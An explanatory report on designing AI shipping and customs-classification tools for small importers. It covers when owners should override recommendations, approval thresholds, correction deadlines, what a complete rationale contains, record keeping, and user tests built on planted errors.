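None of the experiments described here, and none of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review, tested small-business owners on carriers or customs codes. Blanchard and colleagues also note that studies of AI advisers run by organisations in real settings are still rare. The used-car experiments come closest, because ordinary buyers had to weigh a price against facts about a product.

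Most of these tasks had only two possible answers, so people who rejected wrong advice usually got the right answer. But an owner who rejects the code 3919.90 still has to find the correct one among thousands. Counting every rejection of wrong advice as a success would therefore overstate how well owners handle customs advice, unless they had a broker to turn to.

The tools in these experiments were also wrong more often than a good carrier comparison should be. Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues each made half of the advice wrong, and Mishra and colleagues made a quarter of it wrong. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. An owner who has accepted 50 sound shipping recommendations in a row might only glance at the 51st.

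The participants had little to lose because Mishra and colleagues paid them £2.50 regardless of how well they did. A wrong code can cost the Columbus firm thousands of dollars, so its owner has more reason to check, and the maze experiments suggest that this could help. But the owner is busy and may not learn of a customs error for months, so the stakes may not feel urgent when the owner is deciding whether to approve a recommendation. Field studies of overrides, in which people make real decisions at work, can show some of these effects better than a paid online task.

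Most of the participants were like shop owners in that they were not experts. Raees and Papangelis count novices in 20 of their 22 studies. But few people have an opinion about the difference between tariff headings 3919 and 3926, whereas anyone can form one about a student's chances or a used car.

Measuring a tool's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing it with users. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public used leading AI models to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. A customs tool that scores well in tests could also be of little help to its users.

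## When should the user override, and how should the system allow it?

The owner should override a recommendation when they know something relevant that the tool has not used. The Columbus owner might know several things about the film that are not in rate quotes or tariff schedules. A sample is on the desk, so the owner can feel how firmly it sticks. The retailer waiting for the order may have said on the phone that day 45 would do. A driver from one trucking firm may have refused to wait while the staff unloaded by hand.

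People tend to give a vague dislike of sea freight as much weight as a much stronger reason, such as knowing about an order that the tool doesn't include. Suppose the tool forecasts sales of 300 packs next month and the owner expects 500. The owner's figure is right if they have just promised 200 extra packs to a local phone shop, but the tool's is probably right if the owner is only feeling optimistic. An owner who splits the difference will estimate 400 in both cases and be off by 100 packs each time.

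*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, whether or not they had useful information of their own. This habit, which the paper calls naive advice-weighting, raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though its workings stayed hidden. A third experiment steered people towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of information it lacked, which cut the error by 34%.

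A shipping tool can copy both measures by listing its inputs and asking, "Do you know anything that isn't on this list?" The wording of the next question matters too. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking people for a full forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. Asking only for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions, because people are inconsistent when they process data the algorithm already has. Experiments with students and online workers supported this. The tool should therefore ask the owner, "How many extra packs will the phone shop take?" and add the answer to its own forecast of 300.

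The owner's information also has to be new to the tool. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the value of AI advice partly as what it adds to the person's existing knowledge. Its subtitle names a related mistake, correlation neglect, or treating overlapping information as independent. If the supplier and the tool both say the container takes 32 days, the owner may feel doubly sure, even though both figures may come from the same carrier's timetable.

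### Correcting an input, changing a preference or replacing the answer

An owner can reach a different action in three ways, and they carry different risks.

| Override | Example for the film | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | The packed cartons take up 1.4 cubic metres, not 1.2 | Recalculates every option |
| Change a preference | Delivery by day 45 is acceptable | Applies the new limit and ranks the options again |
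| Replace the answer | Book air freight anyway | Books air and leaves its calculation as it was |

Correcting an input is usually the safest kind of override because one fact can affect several options. If both freight charges rise in proportion to volume, the larger cartons raise the air price from $1,150 to about $1,340 and the container price from $620 to about $723. After subtracting the $100 expected cost of delay, the container's advantage grows from $430 to nearly $520. An owner who changed the booking by hand would have to do these calculations alone.

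A corrected input or preference also stops applying when the facts change. Suppose a one-off promotion raises the cost of a late day from $60 to $400. The container's expected cost rises to $1,287, so the tool switches to air. Next month the owner sets the figure back to $60 and the tool returns to the container. If the owner had instead told the tool to always use air for film, the firm would pay $430 too much on every ordinary shipment until somebody remembered the instruction.

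Owners can misuse this freedom by raising the cost of a late day until the tool recommends air freight. This only wastes money on freight, and the altered figure stays on record. Changing customs facts is more serious, because an owner who changes "sticks firmly" to "sticks lightly" to get a customs code with a lower duty is preparing a false declaration. The tool should accept the correction but ask how the owner knows, and keep the supplier's specification or a photo of the adhesive test with the answer.

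The owner still has to replace the answer when the tool has no field for the relevant fact, as with the driver who would not wait. The tool can limit the effect of the replacement by saving it as a rule with a reason and an end date, such as "avoid this carrier for deliveries to the shop until June, because drivers won't wait". The owner can then still use the carrier for a warehouse with a loading dock.

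The owner should almost never type in a replacement customs code. An owner who doubts 3919.90 can correct the facts about the film and see whether the code changes, or ask a broker. Picking another code from the list replaces the tool's reading of the tariff with the owner's, and neither is reliable.

### What happened when retailers let their buyers override

The best field evidence comes from a US car-parts retailer whose tool flagged poorly selling products for removal from stores. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the retailer's buyers, called merchants, rejected more than half of the tool's choices. The retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic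 Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for new products. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but merchants hear from suppliers what car dealers are buying. Most of the parts were older, so the losses outweighed the gains.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, 2025) describes a later trial at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could instead adjust the demand forecast that an algorithm used to set the inventory. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The two trials support letting users correct inputs rather than replace answers, but they were separate experiments on different decisions, so the change of method may not explain the whole difference in results.

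The trial also shows when a correction is worth making. Every correction adds some error of its own. If ε is the error in the tool's forecast and η is the merchant's change, the spread of the remaining error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The change reduces the spread only if the covariance is below −½ var(η), which means that people's adjustments must offset the tool's errors by enough to outweigh their own inconsistency. In the study's web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele put var(η) at 2,361 and the covariance at −2,065. The merchants' changes therefore added 2,361 and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,769. Someone with private information can still make a forecast worse if their adjustments are erratic.

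Of the 17,476 products, the fifth with the highest margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain, while adjustments slightly reduced profits on some low-margin products. Yet the 24 merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. A tool could direct the owner's attention better, for instance by prompting a review of the monthly film order but not of a $4 parcel.

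Those merchants bought parts for a living and had contacts at their suppliers. The Columbus owner may know as much about a retailer's plans, but probably much less about ocean carriers. If the firm has never sold the film before, though, the tool has no sales record for it, as with the new car parts, and the owner's conversations with customers may be the best evidence available.

### Why people depart from instructions

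People sometimes override a recommendation without knowing of a better option. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where an algorithm told workers which box to use and how to fill it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew of a better solution and sometimes because they could not or did not want to pack as tightly as the algorithm required.

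The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. Alibaba assigned orders at random to the old or new version. For the targeted packages, the new version cut the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. A shipping tool can learn from repeated overrides in the same way. If the Columbus staff keep choosing a larger box than the tool suggests, the tool should prompt them for the reason and use the larger box in its next price estimate.

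Letting people see how a recommendation works can also lead to bad overrides. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees who decided how many products to send to each store of a fashion company. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Half of the decisions came with advice from a simple weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data, promotions and holidays.

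When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's advice more often and did better with it, although the two models performed similarly. They invented explanations for why the simple average was wrong and overruled it, which led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". But the employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, so readability may explain only part of the difference.

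This need not contradict the experiment in which showing an algorithm's inputs reduced error. Owners can use a list of inputs to see what the tool is missing, whereas they are more likely to argue with the method when they see a simple formula. For example, an owner who sees "one-in-three risk of delay" may recall one container that arrived on time and change the risk to zero. The tool should let the owner freely edit the late-day cost, the carton size and the deadline. If the owner edits the delay risk, the tool should show how many past shipments the estimate is based on before recalculating.

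### AI advice to small firms in Kenya

All of those trials were in large companies. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on people much more like the Columbus owner. From May to November 2023, the researchers gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access through WhatsApp to a business adviser built on GPT-4. The other half received training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School.

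The researchers found that the AI adviser had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either figure.

Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of the answers. Weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Stronger performers picked ideas that fitted their own business. One car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming accessories.

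The model is now old, and comparing carriers is a narrower task than running a business, but the result still weakens the argument that a tool can safely offer any advice because the owner is free to refuse it. Owners who most need help may be the least able to tell which advice to refuse. A tool can reduce this problem by tying each suggestion to a fact about the firm. "Your last 40 film orders had no delivery deadline, so ground service would have saved $92" gives the owner something to confirm or dispute, unlike "Use slower shipping to save money". For harder questions, the tool should offer a person to ask. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence favours adding human coaches to AI advice.

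### Screens that make people think

Giving people some control makes them more willing to use a tool. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model. Many more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even by a few points, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. They forecast better as a result and were more satisfied with the process.

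Letting owners adjust a recommendation can make them more comfortable with it, which helps when the tool is usually right and they would otherwise guess. But comfort is a poor reason to let them adjust customs advice, because a small, nearly meaningless choice might make them more comfortable with a wrong customs code. A vendor should offer a control where the owner's knowledge can improve the result.

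Other designs slow people down. Buçinca and colleagues tested measures that made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. These measures were effective but unpopular, and they helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't. Asking for an answer first is already standard in the laboratory. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure, in which people normally decide once before the advice and once after it. A commercial tool that shows its recommendation immediately may therefore get worse results than those experiments suggest.

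Before it shows any customs code for the film, the tool should ask a factual question the owner can answer, such as "Does it stay tacky and stick firmly to glass, metal and wood?"

Telling people a decision is important may not help. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again with advice from an AI model that was right on 28 of them. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50, faced a stricter accuracy target and read that the disease was life-threatening.

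The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI support but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, when the AI was wrong, people who took one standard deviation longer to decide had roughly three times the odds of keeping a correct first answer. Under high stakes that advantage disappeared (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.99). The experiment was small, and the AI was wrong on only 12 pictures, but the results suggest that a large customs penalty may not by itself make owners catch more errors. A red banner about penalties could make an anxious owner study the screen for longer and then defer to the AI.

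Users can make better use of that extra time if the system links its statements to their sources. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) describes BizChat, a tool that drafts business plans and shows each section beside what the entrepreneur originally told it. Users can click on a source to highlight the matching text, and then edit the plan. In workshops with 14 people in Maryland, attendees also compared plans with their neighbours, and some asked for printed copies. The researchers did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. Still, a printable page of facts would be easy to add, and the owner of a firm with no customs staff could show it to the supplier or another importer.

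All these measures take time. A 30-second pause on each of 20 parcel orders adds ten minutes to a batch that Ship.com says its tool can process in under a minute. The same pause on one customs code a month takes six minutes a year. Vendors can annoy users only occasionally, so they should save interruptions for decisions that are expensive to reverse.

### What the owner can undo, and until when

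The time available to correct a mistake ranges from hours to years. The customs periods below apply to an ordinary US entry like the film's, and the label and booking terms vary by company.

| Action | How to undo it | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a parcel label | Void the unused label and claim a refund | Before the carrier scans it, and often within about 30 days of purchase |
| Booking freight | Ask the carrier or forwarder to change or cancel it | Until the booking's cut-off; later changes cost more, and few are possible after departure |
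| Security filing for ocean cargo | Amend the filing | Before the ship reaches a US port |
| Preparing the entry summary | Change the draft | Before filing, which is due within ten working days of entry |
| Filing the entry summary | Submit a post-summary correction | Within 300 days of entry and at least 15 days before scheduled liquidation |
| Liquidation by CBP | File a protest | Within 180 days of liquidation |
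| Making a false or incomplete declaration | Make a prior disclosure | Before a formal investigation begins, or before the importer knows of one |

The entry summary gives CBP the code, value and duty. A post-summary correction replaces those details electronically, normally through the broker who filed them. The firm then pays any missing duty with interest, or gets a refund.

Suppose the film enters the country on 17 February 2027 and CBP liquidates the entry after the usual 314 days, on about 28 December. The last day for a correction is 13 December, 299 days after entry, because the 15-day limit falls just before the 300-day limit. The firm could protest until late June 2028. CBP can liquidate earlier or extend the period, so the tool should take the scheduled date from CBP's system and recalculate the deadlines if that date changes.

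If CBP liquidated the film under a code with too high a rate, the firm can protest to recover the excess. Under 19 U.S.C. § 1514, the liquidation becomes final if nobody protests within 180 days, so a firm that finds the error later generally can't recover the money. If the firm declared too low a rate, it needs to consider a prior disclosure, which can reduce a penalty even after liquidation. A customs lawyer or broker should decide whether a correction before liquidation also calls for a disclosure.

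These long periods can create a false sense of security. A firm that orders monthly will have imported ten more shipments under the same code by the time the first film shipment liquidates. Fixing the mistake then takes 11 corrections instead of one, and some may need a different procedure. The tool should therefore search for earlier entries of the same product whenever an owner or broker changes a code.

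### Which actions need approval

A review is worth its cost when:

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss if nobody does > cost of the review

The loss should include only what the firm cannot recover. Until the carrier collects the parcel, a wrong label costs almost nothing if the firm can void it for a full refund. The table uses invented figures and values the owner's time at $40 an hour. For customs, the loss is the year of underpaid duty from the earlier example.

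| Review | Chance of an error | Chance of catching it | Loss | Expected saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel label, 30 seconds | 2% | 50% | $5 | $0.05 | $0.33 |
| Freight booking, 10 minutes | 10% | 50% | $430 | $21.50 | $6.67 |
| New customs code, owner alone, 20 minutes | 30% | 10% | $3,600 | $108 | $13.33 |
| New customs code, owner and $150 broker | 30% | 90% | $3,600 | $972 | $163.33 |

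Reviewing every label costs more than it saves here, but reviewing a freight booking is worth the cost. An approval button does little good if the user can't judge what they are approving. The owner's check of a customs code is still worth the cost, but the broker's check adds far more value because the broker is much more likely to recognise an error.

Good average performance doesn't protect a firm against a rare, very large mistake. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that automatic pricing once set a textbook's price at $23 million, and that another failure priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Automatic label buying therefore needs fixed spending limits, for example $25 a label and $300 a day, which the software enforces regardless of its model's confidence.

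Explicit approval makes sense for a freight booking, a carrier the firm hasn't used before, a purchase above the limit and any change to the importer's registration. It also makes sense for any new or changed customs declaration, which should go through a broker as well. The approval screen should state the action in full, including the price and the deadline for changing it, as in "Book 180 kg of film on the shared container for $620; cancellation is free until Thursday", rather than just "Approve recommendation".

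Approvals become less useful the more often users have to give them. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings and found a sharp drop in visual processing by the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Business owners could likewise pay less attention to shipping approvals over time. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, an owner who approves 20 a day will see an error about once every 50 working days, and by then may be clicking without reading. Asking for fewer approvals and highlighting what has changed since the last one should work better than adding another confirmation box.

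A tool may also start acting without approval after the owner has approved its choices many times. This is reasonable for parcel labels, but 50 approvals are limited evidence of accuracy. Even if all 50 choices were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, because a tool with that rate would still get 50 in a row right about once in 22 tries. The owner may also have approved choices that were wrong. The tool should count delivered parcels and final invoices instead of approvals, so customs codes can't qualify for automatic approval in a few weeks.

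Any permission should specify a product, a carrier and a price limit, and expire after a set time. It should end immediately if one of the facts behind it changes, such as the strength of the film's adhesive.

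## What does a complete rationale look like, and how can it be tested?

A complete rationale gives an owner what they need to accept, correct or refuse a recommendation. The rationale for the screen film takes up two screens. The owner reads the first before approving anything and can open the second if something looks doubtful.

The example below assumes that a licensed customs broker runs the tool, so the tool can show a full US code and the duty. A tool run by anyone without a license would have to stop at 3926.90. The example is set on Monday 11 January 2027, a week before the film leaves Shenzhen, and the owner has already answered the tool's question about the adhesive.

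### The first screen

> We recommend the shared container for $620. It should reach Columbus on 19 February, but there is a one-in-three chance that it will miss your 22 February deadline. If it does, it will be five days late on average. You can cancel for free until Thursday. The main alternative is air freight for $1,150, which should arrive on 27 January. Air is the better choice if each late day costs you more than $318, but you entered $60. At today's duty rates, the landed cost should be $7,840 to $8,120 in nine cases out of ten. Proposed US duties could add up to $600, or up to $1,650 if trade talks with China fail. Air freight would clear customs on 26 January and the container on 17 February. If the duties start between those dates and add more than $430, air is cheaper. The customs code is 3926.90.99 because you told us that the film sticks only lightly. If a sample sticks firmly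 to glass, painted metal and wood and stays tacky, you can select "Correct this fact", and we will hold the customs filing until a broker has checked the code.

This rationale is about 180 words, which most people can read in under a minute. The action comes first because the owner needs to know what they will buy by pressing the approval button and how long they have to change their mind. The second paragraph lets them choose air freight if they know a late delivery would cost more than the figure the tool uses.

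The cost range helps the owner price the film and decide how much cash to keep. The proposed duties would normally belong with the details, but here they could reverse the choice of transport. An owner who sees them can use the free cancellation period to ask the broker which duty would apply to the film.

The last paragraph gives a single product fact because a full description would make the one that matters harder to find. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) describes a self-adhesive reflective film in rolls more than 20 cm wide, which belongs under 3919.90. Two systems that look up tariff text before answering put it under headings for ordinary plastic film. The paper concludes that such failures often happen because a system fails to identify which rule is decisive, even when it has the relevant text. For those rolls, the owner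 would need to check the adhesive and the width, but the width doesn't matter for the Columbus film because it isn't in rolls.

### The second screen

The second screen holds the evidence and the less likely choices. The owner can skip it for a routine order, but each part should help with a decision.

| Part | What the owner sees | What the owner can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected shipping options | Slower ocean service: $480, arrives 28 February, six days after your deadline. Another container service: $650, same dates and delivery record as our choice. | Whether to ask the retailer for more time |
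| Closest rejected code | 3919.90, which applies if the adhesive is strong. | Whether to test another sample or ask the broker |
| Assumptions | 180 kg and 1.2 cubic metres, from the supplier's packing list. $60 per late day, from you. Delay risk: 50 of the last 150 shipments on this lane were late. No customs examination, which would cost about $400. | Which figure to correct, and whether to keep $400 in reserve |
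| Sources and dates | Freight quotes from 11 January, valid until 15 January. Duty rates checked 11 January. Explanatory Notes to heading 3919. CBP's 2010 ruling on lightly adhesive phone protectors. | What to read, and whether to refresh a quote |
| Commercial interests | We earn nothing on the recommended service. We would earn $40 on the $650 service. | Whether to compare prices elsewhere |
| Correction deadline | 13 December 2027, if the film enters on 17 February and customs follows its usual schedule. | When to recheck the code |

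A rationale should include the closest rejected code because it is often close to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues examined the 158 products for which their system's first-choice heading differed from the reference. In 102 of them, the system had kept the reference heading as a candidate but ranked another one higher. The system also marks which words of a cited rule affected its decision. A shipping tool could similarly highlight "permanently tacky" in the notes to heading 3919, so that the owner doesn't have to search a page of legal text.

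A rationale that gives the correction deadline also needs to state when it applies. In a July notice (Federal Register, 2026), CBP lists the types of entry that an importer can correct electronically before liquidation. The list doesn't include informal entries, the simpler type that importers commonly use for shipments worth up to $2,500, so the tool can't copy the film's deadline onto a $1,500 repeat order. Importers also can't use this procedure to change the importer of record or to correct an entry that CBP is reviewing.

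If the original code carried too low a duty rate, the firm must also enrol in CBP's payment system before correcting it, because importers have had to pay any extra duty from these corrections electronically since 5 August 2026. The firm can pay straight away or wait for a bill at liquidation, but it can't file a second correction until it has paid for the first. According to Willson International's *Liquidation Overview* (2025), CBP may liquidate an entry early when it involves a refund or a voluntary payment, which would bring the correction deadline forward.

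### A poor rationale for the same film

The following version also recommends the container. The letters mark phrases that invite more confidence than they have earned.

> We recommend ocean freight with our trusted partner (A). Our AI analysed more than 200 factors, including season, port congestion and carrier performance (B), to find the best balance of cost and reliability (C). Your landed cost will be $8,009.08 (D). The customs code is 3919.90.50, with 96% confidence (E). Under General Rule of Interpretation 1, the wording of the headings and notes determines classification, and heading 3919 covers self-adhesive plastic film (F). AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information (G).

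| Mark | Why the confidence is unearned |
|---|---|
| A | "Trusted" replaces the carrier's delivery record, and "partner" may mean that it pays the vendor. |
| B | A long list of inputs sounds thorough, but the owner can't see whether any of the values are wrong. |
| C | No alternative or price difference supports "best". |
| D | The cents suggest certainty, although the freight bill could easily be $140 higher or lower. |
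| E | The owner can't tell what the 96% measures or how often codes with that score turn out to be right. |
| F | The rule is real, but nobody has checked whether the film meets the adhesive test. |
| G | The owner doesn't know which statement to verify, or how. |

An owner might well prefer this version because it is less than half as long as the good first screen and requires them to do almost nothing. Its carrier choice is also correct, which could make the wrong customs code more believable.

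The tool should drop most of these phrases, but some could become useful with more information. A confidence score is useful if the tool adds, "Brokers changed 24 of the last 200 codes with this score." A legal rule is worth including with a fact the owner can check. A warning is useful when it names the doubtful fact, such as an assumed adhesive. The tool can omit the list of 200 factors, since developers can inspect it elsewhere.

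### What to keep for a customs inquiry

US importers must keep most records about an entry for five years from the entry date, under eCFR's *Part 163—Recordkeeping*, so the film's records must be kept until 17 February 2032. The definition of records covers information that a firm makes or normally keeps in the course of business and that relates to an import, including correspondence and electronic data. It doesn't mention AI, but it is probably broad enough to include a saved rationale and the product description the owner typed in.

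CBP can demand the documents that the law requires for entry, such as the commercial invoice, and the firm normally has 30 days to produce them. If it fails to do so through negligence, the maximum penalty for each shipment is $10,000 or 40% of the goods' appraised value, whichever is lower. For a wilful failure, the maximum is $100,000 or 75% of the value, again whichever is lower. On $6,000 of film, these limits would be $2,400 and $4,500.

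The firm must also be able to retrieve its records, and a vendor may delete them when a subscription ends. The owner should therefore export the file for each entry and store it somewhere the firm controls. For the film, it should include:

- both screens of the rationale, with the date and the version of the tool
- the supplier's specification, and dated photos of the adhesive test
- the question sent to the broker, the facts that went with it, and the written answer
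- any fact or recommendation the owner changed, with the reason
- the invoice, packing list, transport documents and proof of payment
- the entry summary that the broker filed, and any later correction

The regulations allow importers to discard packing lists much sooner, generally 60 days after the release period ends. The firm should still keep the film's packing list because it supports the weight and volume in the rationale.

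Saving the rationale does not by itself prove reasonable care. Suppose CBP asks in 2029 why the firm declared 3926.90.99. The rationale can show that the tool suggested this code because of a light adhesive, but not that anyone peeled off the backing and tested the adhesive. If the screen had labelled the adhesive "assumed" and the owner filed without checking, the saved copy could count against the firm.

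The file also needs evidence of the importer's own conduct. The *Reasonable Care Checklist*, which CBP's predecessor, the U.S. Customs Service, issued "for guidance" in 1997, includes questions such as whether a knowledgeable person in the firm reviewed the documents and whether the importer gave its expert complete information. An AI rationale can't show either, but the broker's reply and the owner's notes can. Even a complete file doesn't guarantee that CBP will accept the code. According to CBP's *Reasonable Care (A Checklist for Compliance)*, the agency fixes the final classification and value after the importer has declared them.

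In a webinar on customs enforcement, Foley & Lardner (2025) advised importers to record the reasons for their decisions. It also suggested asking customs counsel for a "reasonable care memorandum", which it said can be strong evidence if CBP questions an import. Law firms sell these memos, and one could cost more than the duty on a $6,000 order. A broker's written answer is more realistic for the Columbus firm, unless it plans to import the film for years.

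### Testing the rationale with planted errors

A vendor can test whether its rationale works by giving people recommendations that contain known errors and counting how many errors they catch. Airport security has long used this method. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

The participants should be owners or managers of small firms who have no customs training. The vendor randomly assigns each person to one of three versions: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a rationale, or the recommendation with the same rationale and links to its sources. Everyone judges the same 12 recommendations, eight right and four wrong, in random order. They get a case file with the supplier's documents, the carriers' quotes and a short video of each product.

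Each planted error should change what the participant ought to do, and the case file should contain enough to reveal it. Four errors could be:

1. The tool reads a 35-day deadline as 25 days, removes the container and recommends air.
2. It recommends the $650 container service and leaves out the $620 one.
3. It assumes that a film has a strong adhesive, but the video shows it barely sticking.
4. It classifies a finished car air-conditioning filter as a paper product because the filter is made of paper. Zhang and colleagues' system made this mistake.

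A broker should first check that the answer key is correct. The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper lists a bicycle padlock among the system's errors, but the reason printed beside it supports the code the system chose.

The wrong recommendations also need rationales as polished as those for the right ones, or people will spot them by their style. Kim and colleagues did this by asking ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and, in a separate chat, why the incorrect answer was correct, then making only minor edits. A vendor could copy their 50-person pilot test to remove errors that everyone or no one catches.

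Participants can accept each recommendation, correct a fact, reject it or send a question to a broker. The vendor should count an error as caught only if the person identifies the wrong fact or asks the broker about it. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would be credited with catching every error. The share of correct recommendations that people reject measures the harm done by making them more suspicious.

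Time and confidence are also worth measuring, but a vendor that measured only confidence could mistake a longer answer for a better one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent an average of 0.89 minutes on a question with the answer alone and 1.44 minutes with an explanation and sources. Their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.61 on a seven-point scale, but they rejected hardly any more of the wrong answers.

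### How many people the test needs

Suppose people catch 40% of planted errors with the recommendation alone, and the vendor hopes that the rationale will raise this to 60%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each person judges one planted error, the number needed for each version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

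The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the first 0.5 is the average of 40% and 60%. Three versions would need 291 people.

Giving each person four planted errors reduces the number of people needed for each version below 97, but not to a quarter of it, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the vendor multiplies 97 by 1 + (3 × 0.2), which gives about 155 judgements. At four judgements per person, that is 39 people for each version, or 117 in total. Comparing all three pairs of versions raises the chance of a false alarm, and a standard correction increases the total to 156.

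A rise of 20 percentage points may be too much to expect. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources without an explanation raised the share of correct answers to misleading questions from 21.8% to 31.8%. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 123 people for each version, even with four planted errors per person. Kim and colleagues based their target of at least 300 participants on pilot data, which is safer than guessing the correlation.

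The smaller test also gives only a rough estimate of how often users reject correct recommendations. With 39 people judging eight correct recommendations each, and the same correlation, a difference of less than about ten percentage points in needless rejections could be chance. A vendor that wants to claim its rationale doesn't increase needless rejections needs a larger test. It should also decide in advance how many needless rejections it will accept for each extra error caught, and publish that rule with the results.

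A small vendor that can't recruit 117 business owners can still learn by watching a few use the screens and asking them to think aloud, as Kim and colleagues did with 16 people before their experiment. From these sessions, the vendor can't measure how many errors people catch, but it could find that three owners in a row read "sticks lightly" as a selling point and never tested the film.
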